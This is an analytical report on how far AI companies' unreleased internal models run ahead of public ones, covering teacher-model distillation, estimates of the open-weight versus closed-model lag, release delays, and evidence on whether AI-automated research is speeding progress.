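Meta announced Behemoth on 5 April 2025 as a teacher for the two smaller models it released that day, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) calls Behemoth the company's most powerful model yet and credits it with "substantial quality improvements" in Maverick. Meta said it wasn't releasing Behemoth yet because the model was still training. At that point, it looked like Meta would use Behemoth as a teacher first and release it later.

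Meta kept delaying Behemoth's release. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially and that Meta expected to release it in the autumn or later. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* reports that testing stopped when Meta set up its new Superintelligence Lab. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company had never released everything it developed.

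Behemoth was therefore a real unreleased teacher, but it probably did little to put Meta's staff ahead of the public. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an early version beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests but fell behind o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike Behemoth, those three are reasoning models, so the comparison is weak evidence of the quality of Meta's pre-training, but it does show that outsiders could already use better models.

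The student models didn't do well either. Fortune (2026) describes Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud". Distillation from a huge teacher may have improved Maverick, but not enough to make it a leading model.

### Did Claude 3.5 Opus teach Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, which was to be the largest model in its family. In December 2024, Patel and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic had finished training it and that it performed well. They wrote that Anthropic had used it to produce training data for the "new Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and to judge that model's answers. Sonnet became much better without becoming much more expensive to run, so on this account Anthropic had little reason to sell Opus.

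The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, appeared to deny this. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, contrary to some rumours, no larger or more expensive model had any part in Sonnet's training.

The two statements may be about different models, so both could strictly be right. Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a version it released in June 2024 and an improved one it released that October. Patel and colleagues meant the October version. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, between about January and April 2024, which fits only the June version.

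But Amodei's denial reads more naturally as covering both versions. He was comparing DeepSeek's new model with the October Sonnet, which customers were using in January 2025, and he was responding to rumours like those SemiAnalysis had published. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* also interprets him as denying that Sonnet learned from Opus. On that reading the two accounts conflict, and if Amodei meant only the June version, his statement was misleading.

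Amodei knew how Anthropic had trained Sonnet, while SemiAnalysis was reporting from outside the company. But he also had a reason not to mention any larger teacher model, because its cost would have weakened his argument that Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Another account suggests that Opus was not good enough. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that anonymous sources inside Anthropic found its performance lower than expected for its size and cost. SemiAnalysis rejected such stories, but the two accounts are close, since a model can be better than Sonnet and still not be worth its price. Cost seems fairly likely to have been part of the reason Anthropic did not sell Opus. Whether Opus taught Sonnet remains disputed, so it shouldn't count as a confirmed case of a large model used as a teacher.

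### Unreleased teachers at other companies

Google has come closest to confirming the practice in general. In the Latent Space interview, recorded in February 2026, the host asked whether Google was keeping a very large Ultra model and distilling from it. Dean replied that Google had many kinds of models, including internal ones "not necessarily meant to be released or served", and that it could also distil Flash from Pro.

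Answering a question about teachers, Dean confirmed that Google has models it doesn't intend to sell. But he did not name one or say which Flash model had learned from it. Some or all of the Flash models could have learned from a version of Pro, which customers can use.

Anthropic's Model 2 may be a more recent example of a large model kept as a teacher, since staff use it to generate data and the company has no plans to release it. Some of that data may be used to train public models, but developers also generate data for tests and experiments. It is unclear whether OpenAI or the Chinese developers keep large models only as teachers. Public reports about Chinese developers are mostly about their use of other companies' models, which doesn't show what they have built themselves.

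### What does the student keep?

Dean said that a distilled model can get "very close" to the largest model's performance. For several generations, Google's new Flash model has been as good as the previous Pro or better, which the leaders of the Gemini project called a pleasant surprise in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Distillation doesn't explain all of the gain, because Google also improved its data and training methods between generations, so comparing a student with its own teacher would be a fairer test.

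In autumn 2026, the cloud company Together AI ran a comparison of this kind on one narrow skill, translation into Lao. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B had produced Thai, a related language, instead. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes how the company used a much larger model to teach it Lao. The student reached 93% of the teacher's score and kept its ability in Thai. Together AI sells the training service it used, so it had an interest in a good result. A model that comes close to its teacher in translation can also remain far behind it in mathematics.

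A student model does not necessarily inherit all of its teacher's other traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open-weight models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve their financial reasoning. They first measured how much the teacher censored its answers, using 76 pairs of questions, each with one question that was sensitive in China and a similar control. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on the sensitive questions. The students became better at finance but were no more censored than the original American model.

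Lessons about finance presumably contain few questions about Chinese politics, so the students had little chance to learn the censorship. The same limit probably applies to useful abilities. If a teacher is good at planning long research projects but its examples are all short coding problems, the student may never learn to plan such projects.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on its own outputs, without a larger teacher, and it scored the same in finance as the one trained with DeepSeek as its teacher. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from training on suitable problems rather than from the larger teacher. Their company, CTGT, sells specialised models for finance, so this result suits its business, but it has published the data and models for others to check.

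A student has fewer parameters than its teacher and usually can't store as many rare facts. Dean still sees a need for the larger model in deep reasoning and very complicated mathematics. He added that users give models harder tasks as the models improve, so a student that is good enough for last year's work may not be for this year's. A small model's performance can also be uneven across benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Opus 5 on DeepSWE but ranked only tenth on Artificial Analysis's broader index.

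### Does distillation narrow the gap or hide it?

Whether using a model as a teacher widens or narrows the gap between internal and public models depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Suppose its best internal model scores 160 on a general index and its public model scores 152. If the company distils the internal model into a new public one that scores 157, the gap falls from eight points to three. If it had sold the internal model instead, there would be no gap.

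Most customers probably lose little when a developer sells them the student instead of the teacher. The teacher costs many times as much to run, which would make it too expensive for everyday use, and a good student has most of its ability at a price they can pay. Customers with very hard problems lose more, because the difference between teacher and student is probably largest on those problems, and they might have paid for the teacher.

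Distillation also makes the remaining gap harder to see. Outsiders can test the student, but they can't tell from its scores whether it had a teacher or how good that teacher was. A surprisingly strong small model doesn't prove that a stronger hidden one exists, since the finance experiment produced equally good students with and without a larger teacher. An unreleased teacher can also be huge and still be worse than models already available to the public, as Behemoth was.

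## Do comparisons of open and closed models understate the gap?

Several groups track how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and most of their recent estimates are between two and six months. All of these estimates compare released models, so they understate the gap between open-weight models and the best models that exist. The developers of open-weight models may not be further behind their closed rivals than the estimates suggest, because both have unreleased models.

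### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best-known estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) behind the best closed one. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test significance, it resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This low threshold makes the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the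 average lag rose to six months.

The six-month figure fits the 8-point gap better. Epoch AI found that the top score rises 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the strict test works. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had been available since 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind on its first day. If no better open-weight model had come out, the lag would have grown to 191 days by 28 May.

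In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three in its headline. The new figure is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the earlier estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and used a different method, averaging over levels of ability instead of days. The gap also varied a lot. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model in 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

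*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Like the ECI, that index puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level on 1 September. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

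It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the first strong closed model of each new kind. It found a lag of 8.5 months for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and, for the coding agents that followed, 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5 and six months for GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the lag halves with each generation.

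That trend depends on the choice of tests. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after only 130 days. But on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell 12 points short of o1-preview, and an updated version didn't match it until May 2025.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a single index can be misleading. In June, a trend line through Artificial Analysis's main index suggested that the lag between open and closed models would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index.

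### Why do private tests show a longer lag?

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that benchmarks with public questions understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each benchmark, it measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passed each of a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. This gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

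Developers can train a model on public benchmark questions, or on tasks that closely resemble them, and developers of open-weight models seem to do this more than developers of closed models. Epoch AI warns that its comparison could therefore understate the gap. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

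Some problems with private tests could exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside cloud companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI, for example, has had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which may have helped its models pass thresholds early. The lag on unfamiliar work is therefore probably longer than four months, but it may be shorter than eight to ten.

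The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both kinds of benchmark. This contradicts the steady halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

| Scale | Period or date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| ECI, generous test | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| ECI, strict test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
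| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Missing scores can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. In October 2025, Epoch AI noted that some of the newest, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did not yet have enough test results for an ECI score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, had no score in the data for the later estimate. On Artificial Analysis's main index, it was only 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag that *How far behind is open-source AI?* had recorded by June.

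### Adding the release delay

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed model that went on sale four months ago, and the closed model's developer had finished it two months before that. The open-weight model then trails the internal frontier by six months:

lag behind internal models = lag behind public models + release delay of the matched closed model

= 4 + 2 = 6 months

The delay to add is the time between finishing and releasing the older closed model, which the open-weight model has just matched. If the closed developer now takes five months to release its newest model, the gap is still six months, because the date it finished the older model has not changed.

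Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that long safety tests at Anthropic and OpenAI make open-weight models seem to catch up faster than they do. They reply that long delays are nothing new, since OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They put the delay for Anthropic's Mythos-class model at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished it in mid-February. This is a reasonable reply about the trend, but correcting the 4.8 months that Kimi K2.6 took to match Opus 4.5 requires the delay for Opus 4.5 itself, about which outsiders know little.

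The delay between training and release is better documented for GPT-4, at seven months. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, as having caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Adding the seven months gives a gap of about 21 months, which is probably too long because OpenAI was still improving GPT-4 during those seven months.

The correction for Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably much smaller. Anthropic's staff may have had Fable 5.1 for two to six weeks before its release, if the informal estimate for updates is right. Kimi K3.1 Pro would then have been 78 to 106 days behind the internal frontier when its weights came out, instead of 64.

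The correction could be larger for Amazon Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, for 105 days before Fable 5's release. The lag was therefore 280 days, or about nine months, if that early version was already as good as Ergo, and shorter if it was weaker.

All these corrections assume that the matched model was the first to reach its level. Another company may have had an equally good internal model earlier, which would make the true lag longer.

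The same correction works for the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the developer of the matched closed model had held it for two months before release, the total lag would be 6.4 months. Internal models could then complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as open-weight models could, assuming internal models improve at the same rate as public ones.

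### Open-weight developers have unreleased models too

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 but published the weights only on 4 November. For customers who did not need the weights, the lag behind Fable 5.1 was 52 days instead of 64. Moonshot's staff must have had the model even earlier. Willison reported that Moonshot also offered Kimi K3 first through its website and API, and promised the weights by 27 July. Mozilla's ranking of top models has a separate label for models whose developers have promised the weights but not yet published them.

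Alibaba, another Chinese company, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but not those of some of its best. Epoch AI's data lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. At its release around the start of April 2026, it scored 149.1, slightly more than the 148.2 of Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model at the time. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* named Qwen 3.7 Max, which also lacks open weights, as Alibaba's best model. An estimate based only on open-weight models therefore makes Alibaba look further behind than it is.

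To compare what two developers have internally, the open-weight developer's own delay has to come off the total:

lag between internal models = public lag + closed developer's delay − open-weight developer's delay

The table shows the result for a public lag of four months and a closed developer's delay of two.

| Open-weight developer's delay | Lag between internal models |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
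| 12 days | 5.6 months |
| 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 3 months |

If an open-weight developer and a closed one wait equally long before release, the gap between their public models matches the gap between their internal ones. Moonshot's delay in publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro was at least 12 days, a count that starts on 23 October and leaves out any earlier wait. Nobody outside these companies knows whether open-weight or closed developers usually wait longer.

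Open-weight developers may have less reason to build large models for internal use only, because computing power is scarcer for them. Interconnects reports that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when someone joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100 chips. This scarcity makes a big hidden lead at Moonshot less likely, but Moonshot could still have a newer model that is a few weeks from release.

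### How do public indexes treat Mythos?

A limited release such as Claude Mythos Preview falls between a public release and an internal model, and the indexes treat it differently. Epoch AI does not exclude a model just because the public cannot use it. Its database has a category for unreleased models, and at least one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B, has an ECI score. But outsiders can rarely run enough tests on a restricted model to give it a score.

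Epoch AI acknowledges that its open-closed comparison may understate the gap because closed developers do not always release their best models. Its cybersecurity index uses some additional tests, so a restricted model can appear there without a general score. Epoch AI marks such models "No General ECI".

Raschka's comparison includes only closed models that the public can use, so Mythos-class models enter it on 9 June 2026, with Fable 5, rather than on 7 April, when partners got Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their restrictions, so an index can measure most of what Mythos 5 can do by testing Fable 5. But Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, including the weaker model that answers blocked requests. The score can therefore be lower than the model's ability on restricted topics.

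Including Mythos Preview would have noticeably widened the capability gap, but only briefly. On 20 April, the best public closed model in Epoch AI's data was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7 points, about 6 more than Kimi K2.6. *How good is Mythos?* calculated an unofficial score of 160.35 for Mythos Preview, which would widen the gap to nearly 9 points. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and from then on including Mythos Preview added only about one point.

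Including Mythos Preview would not have changed the lag in months in April, because Kimi K2.6 was still at the level closed models had reached in late 2025. Including it affects the lag only once an open-weight model gets that good. Amazon Ergo may be such a model. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as Ergo on the Progress Index, counting from 7 April raises Ergo's lag from 175 to 238 days.

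For hacking, the effect depends on the task. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend on its cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview about seven months ahead. Leaving out Mythos Preview would therefore hide about four months of progress in writing exploits. It might hide much less progress in finding flaws, since the security startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

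### Which comparison answers which question?

Someone choosing a model to buy should compare public models, since nobody sells the internal ones. Private tests, or a trial on the buyer's own work, are a better guide than public benchmarks. On 3 December, a company using open-weight models was 93 days behind the best closed ones if it accepted Chinese models, and 177 days behind if it wanted an American one. A lag can be worth accepting if the price is low enough. In September, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's main index. Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model because it keeps making new and more valuable tasks possible.

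Comparing both companies' internal models, using the formula that subtracts the open-weight developer's delay, gives a better estimate of what a rival can build. But rivals can start copying a model only after they can use it or learn how it works. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company releases a major advance and others then work out how the company did it, partly through distillation. If rivals depend on the release to catch up, each extra month that a closed developer waits can extend its internal lead by as much as a month.

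Governments may need to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model as good as the best one that exists today. That depends partly on how long the developer of today's best internal model waits to release it. If the developer releases it in two months and open-weight models take another four to catch up, the answer is six months.

Open-weight models took longer to match the Mythos class. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Open-weight models therefore caught up in general ability within 148 days (about five months) of Fable 5's release, which was up to 253 days (more than eight months) after Anthropic's staff first received Mythos Preview.

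## Will automating AI research widen the gap?

Automating AI research could widen the gap between internal and public models in two ways. If models improve faster, a three-month delay leaves customers further behind a company's staff. Companies might also make customers wait longer, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its developer. The first effect follows directly from faster progress, and there is good evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic. It is much less certain that companies will delay releases longer.

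Neither effect requires full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, but that it was giving AI a growing share of its development work and working faster as a result.

### How much progress fits into three months?

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. At the new rate, a three-month lag covers as much progress as 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 months did at the old rate. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates. The last column shows how short the lag would have to be to keep the capability gap at its old size.

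| Pace compared with before | Value of a 3-month lag, in months of old progress | Lag that would keep the gap unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.3 | 2.7 months |
| 1.4 times | 4.2 | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 times | 5.7 | 1.6 months |
| 2.9 times | 8.7 | 1.0 month |

Faster research shortens the lag a little by itself, because new models arrive sooner. In the earlier example, a company finishes a model every three months and releases it two months later, for an average lag of 3.5 months. If the company starts finishing a model every month and a half and still takes two months to release it, the average lag falls to 2.75 months. But at 1.9 times the old pace, the company makes as much progress in 2.75 months as it used to make in 5.2, so the gap still grows by about half.

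To stop the gap from growing, the company would also have to shorten the release delay. AI can help it write classifiers and run automated tests faster, but can't do much to shorten a trial with human participants or an outside evaluation that lasts 20 business days.

METR's baseline was already fast, because it starts around the time of the 90% speed-up that Epoch AI found across the industry. If we combine that speed-up with METR's industry-wide estimate of a further 1.4-fold increase, three months in 2026 bring about as much progress as eight months at the pace of early 2024. This figure is rough because the two estimates use different indexes.

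### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined time equalled about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

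Brinsa reports that METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own test scores. One of the dates METR used was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Unlike launch dates, this date allows models that never went on sale to be placed on the same timeline as those that did.

The figure of 1.9 comes from scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability, and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also analysed the data in other ways, such as with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the interval understates the true uncertainty.

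When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also make the later speed-up look bigger than it was. This fits the evidence that Mythos Preview was a big jump for Anthropic but a fairly ordinary one for the industry.

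Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an earlier Anthropic system card had put the speed-up at about 1.7 times, and the recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Looking only at public models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump with the Mythos models and then returned to its old pace. That was a reasonable reading in June, when the ordinary Opus models were still on the old trend line, but the newer internal models make it less likely.

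METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this condition. Doubling the pace on gradable tasks may do much less for a customer who needs good judgement on a vague problem.

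Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so its finding does not seem simply to reflect its expectations. He also writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What Anthropic removed

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The last two matter most for predicting the gap. By Mowshowitz's account, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but readers can't check the analysis behind that conclusion.

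Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It added that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. It still told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

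METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report at the same time and agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low. It calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, so it preferred "roughly two" to the public version's "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report. Its review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. Such a speedup now seems to have happened over the following months.

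### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In late 2025, other factors probably played a large part, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

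A new training method can also speed up AI progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models seemed to explain it. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain all of the later speed-up, but developers may still have been getting better at training them.

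One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, the average estimate from staff was that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence.

Twelve times faster and twice as fast could both be roughly right. Suppose AI makes a share f of the research process 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then:

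1 / (1 − f + f/12)

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives 1.8 when f, the share of research that AI does, is just under half. The rest might include waiting for training runs or deciding which results to trust. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would be only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

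AI would have to take on some of the remaining work for progress to speed up much more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life". If AI begins to do more of this work independently, the same three-month lag will soon equal more than 5.7 months of progress at the old pace.

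### Is research speeding up at OpenAI and Google?

OpenAI has said more about what its models can do in research than about how fast it is improving them. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that it could take a paper or an idea for an experiment, run the experiment in OpenAI's code and return the results. The same work used to take a researcher a week, according to 董's *OpenAI押注Astra*, a Chinese summary of reporting by Time magazine. This met OpenAI's goal for the year of automating the work of a junior AI researcher.

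This resembles the Slack poll at Anthropic. It shows that one kind of task takes much less time, but not that OpenAI is improving its models faster. OpenAI has not published an equivalent of METR's figure of 1.9. The chapter on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less than a page long.

An OpenAI manager also described having Astra before its release as a competitive advantage, which fits the idea that companies gain from keeping research models to themselves. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so it did not keep this advantage for long.

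Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment rather than to AI research assistants.

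Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He may have been thinking of newer work than the October study covered, or of faster releases rather than faster gains in ability. The October finding is better evidence because it includes a measured trend.

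Google's experience also shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without improving its models faster. If Google's rate of progress stayed steady while Anthropic's doubled, a three-month lag at Google would still equal three months of progress at the old rate. The gap would then widen at some companies but not others.

### Why companies might wait longer

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the lag to get "much bigger". He argues that as research speeds up, the downsides of releasing a model will grow for the leading company, while the benefits will shrink.

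Much of the work of preparing a release, such as building classifiers and dealing with lawyers, doesn't advance research. A company also has to train the model in skills customers want but its researchers don't need, such as making slides or animated videos. Engineers who do this work could be speeding up the next model instead. The more a few weeks of research would improve the model, the more the company loses by spending those weeks on a launch.

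Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some office jobs from start to finish, though he notes that the employment data don't show this happening yet. If each new model threatened another group of workers, a company might fear that a launch would provoke the public or the government. It could avoid much of that reaction by quietly using the model for research instead.

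Patel thinks a company would earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of today's AI. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because a company has to believe that the race has a winner, that it can win, and that it can pay its bills until then.

Patel also weakens his case about cost when he argues that making a model safe for the public is only part of what a company has to do before it can trust the model to build a successor. A company that took this seriously would already have good monitors and safeguards, so a launch would add less work. His prediction therefore fits a careless company better than a careful one, which is partly why he wants to require companies to release a model before using it to build the next.

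*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a similar choice. OpenBrain, a leading AI company, finishes a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 but does not release it. The company cites safety, but its actual reason is to concentrate on AI research. By July, rivals have released models approaching the level OpenBrain reached in January. OpenBrain responds by selling a smaller version of its next model, Agent-3, and the public first sees AI abilities that OpenBrain's staff have been using for months.

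A scenario can only show how something could happen, but this one combines both sides of the argument. The leader holds back its best model for research, and competition then forces it to sell something. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up measured at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Release decisions have matched the scenario less closely. Anthropic has kept Model 2 for internal work, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, but Model 2 was only slightly better than what customers could already buy.

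### What did AI researchers expect?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully contribute to developing frontier AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, and four expected a public release. The other six gave mixed answers, including three who expected the decision to vary by company.

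Competition was the reason researchers gave most often for secrecy, coming up in 12 interviews. If a company sells an AI system that is good at research, its rivals can use it too. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that are serving customers can't run experiments. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million. Six raised security or the danger that others would copy the model.

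These numbers are a weak guide to what researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and used Claude to sort the answers to this question. Their paper also reports that 17 of all 25 participants expected advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. That is a broader prediction, because a company can sell a weaker version of a model and reserve the full one for itself.

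Events since then have not clearly favoured either group. OpenAI sold Astra even though it could do a junior researcher's experiments. Anthropic sold Fable 5 but blocked it from helping customers build frontier AI models. The researchers who expected something in between seem closest to right so far.

### Why companies might keep releasing quickly

Ten of the researchers thought that financial pressure would push companies to release even models that can do research. One of them, a startup founder, pointed out that the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and that investors want growing revenue. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies spend much of that money on chips, so a company that gives up sales to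 speed up its research may have less computing power for research a year later.

In the short run, experiments compete with customers for scarce chips. Until recently, staff needed few chips compared with customers, but OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, and automated research could use far more. In the long run, though, revenue from customers pays for the chips. A company might accept lower sales if it expects AI to transform research within a few months, but it probably could not if it expects that to take several years.

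AI companies also learn from customers, who use models in fields the companies know little about and find failures that staff miss. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that companies had "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because they had so little expertise outside AI. But an automated research system might not need feedback from accountants or lawyers, so this is a weaker reason to release a model built only to do AI research.

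Successful public models also help developers recruit, because good researchers want to work where the best models are, and candidates can't judge a model that nobody outside the company has used. Hiring still matters if the Anthropic researcher was right that it contributed most to the speed-up.

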